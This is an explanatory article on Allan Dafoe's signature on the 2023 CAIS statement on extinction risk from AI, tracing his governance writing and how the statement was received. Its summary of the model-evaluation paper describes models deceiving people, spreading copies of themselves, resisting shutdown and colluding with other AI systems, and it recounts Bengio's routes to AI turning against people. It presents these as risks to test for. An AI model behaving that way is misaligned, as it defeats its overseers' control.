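# Allan Dafoe's signature on the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI

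## Dafoe's views on catastrophic AI risk before May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement describes the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Allan Dafoe signed it, and by the next day CAIS listed him as leader of the AGI strategy and governance team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

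Dafoe is a political scientist who came to AI from the study of war. At Yale, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*, he worked on peace between great powers, including the "liberal peace" (the rarity of war between liberal democracies) and the role of reputation and honour in starting wars. He then moved to Oxford and founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has since become a non-profit independent of the university. He uses "AI governance" to mean work on the institutions and incentives under which people build and use AI. The related field of AI safety deals with the engineering. He has worked at DeepMind since 2021.

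Dafoe's writing repeatedly uses four terms that are easy to confuse. Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being, as would happen if an AI system wiped out humanity in pursuit of its own goal. Existential risk is broader. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers extinction and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it left billions of people alive. Catastrophic risk is defined by scale, whether or not humanity recovers, and authors set different thresholds for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study that polled 272 experts over three rounds, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. By that standard, a pandemic that killed ten million people would be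 catastrophic but not existential.

Structural risk is the risk of harm, of any size, that arises because a technology changes incentives and competition, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to climate change, although it is hard to blame the damage on any one person's malice or negligence.

### What AI researchers thought of the danger

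In November 2016 Dafoe addressed existential risk in a reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni had written in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not see superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, as a threat to humanity. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the opposite case two years earlier. Etzioni's evidence was a one-question survey on when we will achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people answered, a response rate of 41 percent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that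 few experts saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, which by Etzioni's reasoning meant he was not worried. They first pointed out that Bostrom does not claim in his book that superintelligence is near and denies that anyone can predict its arrival precisely, so a poll about dates does not affect his argument.

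Dafoe and Russell then turned to the surveys. Bostrom had asked experts about danger, which Etzioni had not done. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a questionnaire that they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Dafoe and Russell drew on the answers from the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The two surveys agreed on timing, as more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take over 25 years for human-level AI to become as likely as not.

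Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger can deserve attention now. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this complaint to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because reactors might one day produce cheap electricity. They also recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The risk they described was that people might deploy an optimising system more intelligent than those who set its objectives, fail to predict its actions, and find that they cannot undo them. This could happen without the machine becoming conscious and malevolent.

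In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an unnamed colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk need data and said the rest would become clear with time.

Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument in this exchange, since a date does not answer a question about danger. But their own figure combines "bad" with "existential catastrophe", so it does not show how many researchers feared extinction. Neither man gave a probability of his own.

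Dafoe helped to run a survey and was third author of the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Respondents assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave 25 percent to a good outcome, 20 percent to an extremely good one, 10 percent to a bad one and 5 percent to one described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12 percent wanted less.

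The 5 percent figure could be biased if researchers with strong views were more likely to reply, though Grace and colleagues kept the topic out of the invitation and found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country. A bigger problem is that the answers depended on the wording of the question. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* within 45 years, but the figure rose to 122 years when they were asked when machines could take over all *occupations*, which is nearly the same thing. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) warned against treating the survey's forecasts of timing as especially reliable, because AI researchers are not trained forecasters and nobody has shown that their probabilities are well calibrated. The 5 percent figure is good evidence that concern extended well beyond a few eccentrics,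 which was the point at issue with Etzioni, but it is not a reliable estimate of the risk itself.

The median changed little in later rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The medians were again 5 percent, with 10 percent on one version of the question (Grace, *FAQ*). In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

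### Routes to catastrophe

Dafoe's warning about forecasts is in a footnote to a research agenda he wrote for GovAI in August 2018. In the agenda, Dafoe sets out what a new academic field would have to study, and near the start he names four sources of catastrophic risk.

The first is "robust totalitarianism". Lie detection, autonomous weapons, social manipulation and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders, and make democracies vulnerable to takeover from within. The second is war between great powers, perhaps nuclear. AI might give one side an extreme advantage from striking first, or it might speed up a crisis until humans could no longer manage the escalation. The third, which Bostrom had written about, is broadly superhuman AI whose values do not fully match human ones. Dafoe says this could lead to "human extinction or other permanent loss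 in value". He thinks it is much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing, because safety work plausibly takes time and resources that competitors are reluctant to spare. The fourth is what he calls value erosion, which could happen even if the world avoided the other three. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what keeps it competitive, and those that choose competitiveness gain power and wealth.

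Dafoe names extinction only in the item on misaligned AI. He treats all four risks as what economists call negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible. Because these harms also cross borders and generations, the builders of AI have too little reason of their own to prevent them. His remedy is institutions, broadly defined to include norms and political arrangements. He writes that good institutions could radically reduce the risks and perhaps eliminate them, but that without them it may take a "technical miracle" to get through safely.

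Dafoe is more guarded about probability. He writes in the preface that his focus on extreme risks does not necessarily mean that advanced AI "poses a high probability of extreme dangers", or that extreme risks matter most. He concentrates on them because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes. He dwells on risks more than opportunities partly because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are often less likely to deal with them. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, slides for a talk to machine-learning researchers, he lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that anyone who attends to a technology's risks must think them probable. The possibility of reducing those risks is reason enough to attend to them. This position is coherent but slightly in tension with the line about a miracle, which suggests that he thought the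 danger considerable if governments and companies did nothing.

In a May 2018 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that even without new breakthroughs, extreme systemic risks could emerge from the AI of that year with only more data, sensors and computing power (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). His examples included mass unemployment and a global market controlled by a few firms.

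Risks of this sort fitted badly into the two usual categories of AI harm: misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale, added a third category, structure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Nobody had misused the car, and investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Before these findings, commentators had treated the crash as a simple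 accident caused by the car's vision system, which better engineering could fix. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same career and market pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to regulation and legal liability, which change the pressures on every company at once.

This is much harder between countries, because no higher authority can regulate them. AI can also create the dangerous structure itself. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it possible to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system were used in the war itself.

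Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a perspective that complements those of accidents and misuse. They would mostly agree with the objection that it is not really a third kind of risk, since the Uber crash was still an accident. Their test is whether the risk would stay about the same if one person had behaved differently. This is a useful question to ask about any given harm, but it does not define a separate category of harms that can be counted.

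By September 2020 Dafoe was applying the idea directly to existential risk. In the essay that borrows Ord's definition, he addresses people concerned mainly with the long-term future, many of whom had come to the subject through Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligent agent. He accepts that such an agent would be a sufficient condition for existential risk but denies that it is a necessary one. He offers two other pictures. One is an "ecology" of many AI systems, some of them more like services or corporations than agents. The other is of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that transforms economies and armies even if no individual system is especially powerful.

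Several routes to disaster then open up that need no rogue AI:

- Better sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence.
- A shift in power between countries, or in the balance between attack and defence, could make old bargains collapse and lead to a war between major powers.
- Surveillance, together with machines that replace human labour, could end in a totalitarian order that locks in bad values for good.
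- Manipulation and polarisation could leave democracies too incompetent to steer the development of AI.
- Competition could wear away privacy, equality and in the long run almost anything else that people value but that does not help them to compete.

Of these, permanent totalitarian rule would itself be an existential catastrophe, while a polarised electorate could make some other catastrophe harder to avert. Dafoe uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for the second kind. He compares such factors to smoking, because a policy that reduces smoking can do more against cancer than money for chemotherapy. He offers the list as examples of pathways or risk factors without saying which is which, and he does not estimate how much risk any of them poses. The only numbers are Ord's, which Dafoe reports in a footnote without endorsing. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred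 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Dafoe concludes that researchers should spread their effort across all three pictures because it is so uncertain which is right.

### Testing models for extreme harm

Dafoe's last major publication on the subject before he signed came out only days before the statement and is far more practical. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) has 21 authors from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI, several universities and other groups, with Dafoe listed last. They wanted AI developers to test general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for the ability and inclination to do very great harm.

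They define an extreme risk as one that is extremely large in scale, even relative to how widely people use the model. They suggest a threshold of tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. Severe social and political disruption also qualifies, such as the outbreak of a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of governments and publics. Extinction would qualify, but so would a cyberattack that killed 50,000 people, which is far less severe than the risk in the CAIS statement.

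The paper says developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone intended the model to have them, and for alignment. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting flaws in software, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control. Alignment tests examine whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. They might check whether it pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it could do extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were bad. They should deploy such a model only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its behaviour.

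Under the paper's proposals, worrying test results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one already under way, and may be grounds for not releasing a model. Developers would test their own models, but outside researchers and independent auditors would also get access, though according to the paper there were not yet enough such auditors in 2023.

Shevlane and colleagues call structural risks important, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but leave them out of scope because they depend so heavily on factors outside the model that testing it reveals less about them. So although their definition includes war between states as an outcome, the tests cannot assess much of what Dafoe had written about how AI might cause one. An evaluator can find out whether a model is able to break into a computer network, but not whether two rival governments will rush to deploy it before it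 is safe.

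## The statement and its Google DeepMind signatories

The CAIS statement that Dafoe signed a few days later contains none of this detail. It is one sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

### What a signatory agrees to

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so someone could sign the statement without believing that anyone can eliminate the danger or that companies should stop building AI. The statement describes the task as "a" global priority, so there can be others, and "alongside" does not rank AI above or below pandemics and nuclear war, which are only examples. Alan Robock, a professor of climate science at Rutgers University, signed although the statement does not mention climate change.

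"Extinction" is a strong word because it means that everyone dies, while a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and still leave survivors. The signatories agree that the risk of extinction from AI belongs in the same class as dangers that governments already plan for.

The statement gives no probability, cause, date or policy. Toby Ord, who had put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, signed it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could sign just as sincerely, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The signatures therefore show that the signatories thought the risk worth working on, but not how large they thought it was.

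The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made two points that are not in the sentence people signed. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size, and its text specified that the danger came from "advanced, future AI systems".

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in a preamble on the same page that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS meant the statement to remove that obstacle and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters because a researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear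 of being alone. An anonymous survey can show that researcher that many colleagues agree, but not which ones, or whether they would admit it in public.

In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), CAIS director Dan Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

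In their 2016 reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell wrote that many prominent AI experts recognised the possibility of an existential risk. They listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky as "luminaries" who had pointed to the risks, all of whom were dead by then. The CAIS list opens with two living scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. But a list of people who chose to sign cannot show what proportion of researchers agree, which the surveys tried to measure.

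### The contrast with the pause letter

Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much longer appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

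The pause letter raises concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but does not use the word "extinction". It proposes specific remedies but is rather vague about the worst outcome, while the CAIS statement names extinction but is rather vague about remedies.

Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. A short statement could unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks or about what to do. Judging by who signed, this worked. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories included many leading figures who had stayed away from the pause letter. The most prominent was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. A statement this short could still have included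 a request, however. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, is also a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck, and it asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also refused to sign the pause letter. He later explained that a six-month moratorium would not help unless the whole world, including China, observed it and somebody monitored compliance. He signed the CAIS statement because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, although he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He has since become somewhat more open to slowing down. In July 2026, according to Semafor, he proposed that a US standards body should see new models 30 days before launch, and that the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown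 if major risks emerged.

Some of his staff had disagreed with him about the pause. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to its pause letter includes three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, who all also signed the CAIS statement. Dafoe is not on that list, but it covers only a small fraction of the 27,565 signatures the letter had by early May 2023, and his absence from it does not show that he refused to sign.

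On institutions, the pause letter is closer to Dafoe's published work than the statement he signed is. He and Zwetsloot had favoured legal liability, and the paper on model evaluation proposed outside auditors. But Dafoe and his co-authors on the evaluation paper had tied any delay to a particular model's test results, whereas the letter called for a pause of a fixed minimum length at every laboratory at once.

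### Dafoe's entry and his colleagues

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page lists Dafoe as "AGI Strategy and Governance Team Lead, Google DeepMind". This entry appears in the copy the Wayback Machine saved on 31 May 2023 and in a copy stored in October 2024. According to its press release, CAIS confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that Dafoe's is genuine.

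The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sorted most signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Dafoe in the second group. The label doesn't reflect seniority, since Altman and Bill Gates have it too. The sign-up form on the CAIS page included the option "I am an AI scientist", so the label may reflect what each person chose. It suits Dafoe, who is a political scientist. Miles Brundage and Jade Leung of OpenAI, who are listed beside him, also worked on policy and governance and have the same label.

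Dafoe may not appear on more recent versions of the Center for AI Safety page, but his absence is no sign that he withdrew. The copy stored in January 2026 shows only 50 names, including just five of the Google DeepMind signatories, and Dafoe had been more than a hundred places down the 2024 list.

Dafoe does not appear to have said publicly why he signed, so his reasons have to be inferred from his other work and from the other signatories.

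At least 33 people on the list of 31 May 2023 gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, including two who combined it with a university post. By October 2024 the number had risen to at least 64, including all of the original 33. Both figures are minimums because each copy of the list ends with a "Show More" button. Three of the 64 wrote only "DeepMind", the laboratory's name until Google merged it with the Google Brain team in April 2023.

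The table lists the main kinds of work the signatories did, with examples of each. Most of the other signatories were research scientists and engineers.

| Work at Google DeepMind | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder and chief AGI scientist), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
| Policy, responsibility and security | Allan Dafoe, Helen King (senior director of responsibility), Matthew Botvinick (senior technology and policy adviser), Vijay Bolina (chief information security officer) |
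| Alignment research | Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving (team leads), Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Zachary Kenton |
| Building AI systems | David Silver (a scientist behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program), Timothy Lillicrap (research director), Noah Fiedel (director of research and engineering) |

Lillicrap appears only in the later copy. Sebastian Farquhar, the second author of the paper on model evaluation, was on the list from the start.

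The figure of 64 counts the people who named Google DeepMind as their affiliation when they signed, some of whom may have left by 2024. It excludes James Manyika, a senior vice-president who signed for Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg but signed as chief executive of Inflection AI. It also excludes Anca Dragan, who signed as an associate professor at Berkeley and later joined Google DeepMind. CAIS did not keep affiliations up to date. In October 2024 the page still listed Suleyman at Inflection, although he had left for Microsoft that March.

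On the same 2024 list, about 30 people gave OpenAI as their employer and about 15 gave Anthropic. The three companies differed in size, and nobody knows how many employees in each saw the statement before it came out, so Google DeepMind's larger number does not prove that its staff were more worried. According to Roose, CAIS first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, and it then reached several of the big laboratories, where some employees signed. An employee whose name is missing may have declined to sign or never received the statement.

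Dafoe was not dissenting from his employer by signing. He told 80,000 Hours that before joining DeepMind he had informally advised Hassabis and Legg on the safety, governance and strategy of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). Both men signed, as did the heads of two alignment teams. A signature is stronger evidence of conviction when it is hard to give, and this one was probably easy for Dafoe to give inside the company. It may have been harder for Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar to sign a call for a pause that their chief executive opposed. But Dafoe had been defending the same concern in print since 2016, when he was an assistant professor at Yale, so he was hardly just following his superiors.

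### How the sentence fits Dafoe's earlier views

Much of the statement could have come from Dafoe's own work. In his 2020 essay, he predicted that AI governance would become "among the most important global issue areas", which is close to calling it a global priority. He also had reason to use the word "global", because the harms he feared would cross borders.

The statement gives no date or probability for the risk, which fits Dafoe's earlier arguments. He and Russell had argued against Etzioni that a danger can deserve attention without a date attached, and he had told machine-learning researchers that a risk need not be probable to deserve attention.

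The comparison with nuclear war fits less well. The statement lists AI and nuclear war as separate risks, but Dafoe has written that AI could cause nuclear war, for instance by undermining deterrence. A government that took the list literally might assign AI and nuclear weapons to different departments, and neither would study how one risk could lead to the other. Pandemics raise a similar problem, because the model-evaluation paper counted help with building weapons, which could include biological ones, among the dangerous capabilities.

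This is structural risk, and whether the sentence covers it depends on how one reads "from AI". Taken literally, the phrase includes any way AI could lead to extinction. If AI undermined deterrence and the resulting war killed everyone, that would arguably be extinction from AI, even though nobody had misused a system and no system had malfunctioned. The sentence does leave out structural harms that fall short of extinction, which are most of them. In practice, readers are also more likely to imagine a rogue machine than a war between two frightened governments.

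The second omission is clearer, since the statement does not cover the permanent tyranny Dafoe feared, if people survive under it, or the slow erosion of values through competition. "Existential catastrophe" would have covered both, but the public would have found it harder to understand, and CAIS was writing for them.

The statement does not imply that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) or Dafoe thought these other dangers unimportant. A week later, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* described extinction as one risk among several, along with misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation. It argued that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable, would help against many of them. The same issue compared the race to build AI with overfishing and traffic jams, where people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off. Dafoe had been making much the same point for years.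 CAIS evidently shared much of his view of competition and left it out of the statement so that more people could sign.

The statement differs most from Dafoe's work in leaving out who should act. He had argued that good institutions could radically reduce the danger, and his job was to work out what they should be. The statement mentions no institutions, so a signatory could favour an international agency, national regulation or voluntary testing by companies. Dafoe's most recent proposal was that developers test their models for extreme risks and hold back dangerous ones. Someone could sign the statement and either support or oppose that proposal.

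## How the statement was received

No newspaper, governance newsletter or forum discussion appears to have singled out Dafoe's signature, in 2023 or since. The statement had more than 350 signatories, and reporters mostly named Hassabis, Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also mentions the pop singer Grimes. The Center for AI Safety's press release highlighted notable signatories for journalists, including Hassabis and David Silver from Google DeepMind, but not Dafoe. The critics were therefore writing about other people, mostly chief executives, and some of their objections apply to Dafoe much better than others do.

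### The first headlines

Roose opened his report in the New York Times by putting AI "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, the Business Standard's version of the Reuters story, used almost the same phrase. The signatories had agreed only to the word "alongside", but the press release's headline probably encouraged the stronger reading.

The coverage surprised at least one signatory, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction at all. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. This is an odd reading, because the statement explicitly mentions extinction, but it shows that someone could sign without believing in that risk. It is safer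 to infer that Dafoe believed in it, because his 2018 agenda had named extinction as a possible outcome.

Reporters also noticed that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. This was no surprise, since he had often dismissed such fears in public. The press release pointed out that none of Meta's leaders had signed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) added that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, were also absent.

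Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, signed both the statement and the earlier letter calling for a pause. "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction," he said, according to SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity*. The NonZero Newsletter suggested that the signatories may have chosen the word "extinction" to "turn up the volume", because the pause letter had included milder dangers and had failed to stir much political action.

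### Publicity and regulation

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz questioned the motives behind the statement on the day it was released. He noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), which reported his comments, added that Facebook and other social media companies had once asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote the laws. It also cited a March argument by the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI serves the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, because it implies that the product is very powerful.

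The philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made the most careful version of the case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest risks from technology have so far come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the industry leaders who signed were best placed to do this, and the regulations those leaders had proposed would strengthen their position. The statement itself asks for no regulation, but critics could point to Roose's report that Altman supported making developers of the largest models register for a government licence. A rich company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can.

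The best reply to the charge that the statement was marketing, or a bid for friendly regulation, is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely, and neither motive explains why climate scientists signed. This reply defends the statement better than it defends the executives who signed it. DW reported that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, before partly retracting the threat. A company that wanted to shape the rules in its favour would welcome some and fight others, so the threat does not show that Altman feared regulation more than he sought it.

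The charge of seeking publicity applies only to the executives, as nobody publicised Dafoe's name. The charge about regulation does apply to him, perhaps more than to an ordinary engineer, because his job was to think about how society should govern AI and his employer would have to follow the resulting rules. In his favour, he had voiced the same concern before he joined Google DeepMind, and the outside audits that he and his co-authors proposed would cost the company money. This only partly answers the charge, because Google can afford auditors and a small competitor may not be able to.

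### Present harms

The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the real harms that corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) quotes her list of those harms: discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft and labour exploitation.

Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world was already dealing with a pandemic, a war in Ukraine that made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres immediately. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, then AI's more urgent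 harms should come first. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work on the AI it already has.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a danger may be decades away and also take decades to prepare for. Dafoe and Russell made this point to Etzioni in 2016. The environmentalist Bill McKibben drew on his own experience to make the same point when Fortune asked whether his signature might take attention away from the climate. He said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

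Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), replied that societies "can manage multiple risks at once". In the press release, CAIS called it crucial to address the harms AI already causes, and Hendrycks said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. A week later, CAIS backed several proposals from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms. One was that people should be able to override an AI system's decision.

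Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, raised a version of the objection that Hendrycks's reply doesn't fully answer. Ng argued that regulators have limited time, and that working to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, leaves them less time for data privacy, transparency and antitrust. Rules in those areas would also be less convenient for technology companies. Although a society can manage several risks at once, a small team of officials may have to choose among them. Ng's example doesn't address Dafoe's concern, though, because humans would still give the orders in the nuclear crises that Dafoe feared.

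This objection applies to a governance researcher as much as to any executive, because a researcher's main decision is what to study, and Dafoe chose to focus on extreme risks. He disagreed with Lazar and colleagues about whether public warnings should emphasize extinction, but agreed with them about a good deal else. They feared that power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies would use AI to undermine freedom, and Dafoe had warned of much the same. Both wanted institutions that could deal with unforeseen risks.

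### How it would happen

Ng wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction, and that he would talk to people who might explain it to him. DW pointed out that the one-sentence statement does not explain how.

Hendrycks defended the omission as necessary for agreement, telling Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details". David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had come up with the idea of a single sentence, which he thought would attract broader support than a long letter.

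CAIS did offer explanations elsewhere. Shortly before it released the statement, it published a discussion, summarised by DW, of four ways Bengio thought an AI system might come to pursue goals that clash with humanity's interests. A malicious person could order it to do harm, its makers could specify its goal badly, it could adopt a harmful intermediate goal on the way to a harmless one, or something like natural selection could favour AI systems that behave selfishly. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, Hendrycks also blamed the risk partly on an "AI arms race", which is close to Dafoe's view of competition.

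Bengio's first route partly answers Lazar and colleagues, who took "risks from AI" to imply a rogue machine and thought a "rogue human" with AI's help would be dangerous much sooner. But in all four routes, Bengio explains how an AI system might turn against people and says little about how it would then kill everyone, which is what Ng had asked about.

The statement's brevity also let people with very different beliefs support it. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger now thinks that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Schneier did not believe in the risk of extinction at all.

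The charge of vagueness applies less to Dafoe than to most signatories, including the executives, because he had spent five years publishing work on how AI could lead to catastrophe. But he had described how AI could lead to war and tyranny in more detail than how misaligned AI could cause extinction, which Bostrom had already argued, so Ng could fairly have put his question to Dafoe as well.

### Governments in 2023

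The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes a few serving politicians, among them Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it came out, as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records.

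The tone in Washington changed within months. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described how the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. When reporters later asked her about the statement, she said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The Center for AI Safety also pointed to a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. The statement is very unlikely to have prompted that plan, because Lazar and colleagues mentioned a White House strategy document that discussed extinction risk, apparently the same one, in an essay published on the day of the statement.

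The statement's most prominent official use was in September 2023, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in full in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Because the statement didn't commit anyone to specific action, it was easy for researchers to sign and politicians to quote.

### The statement in 2025 and 2026

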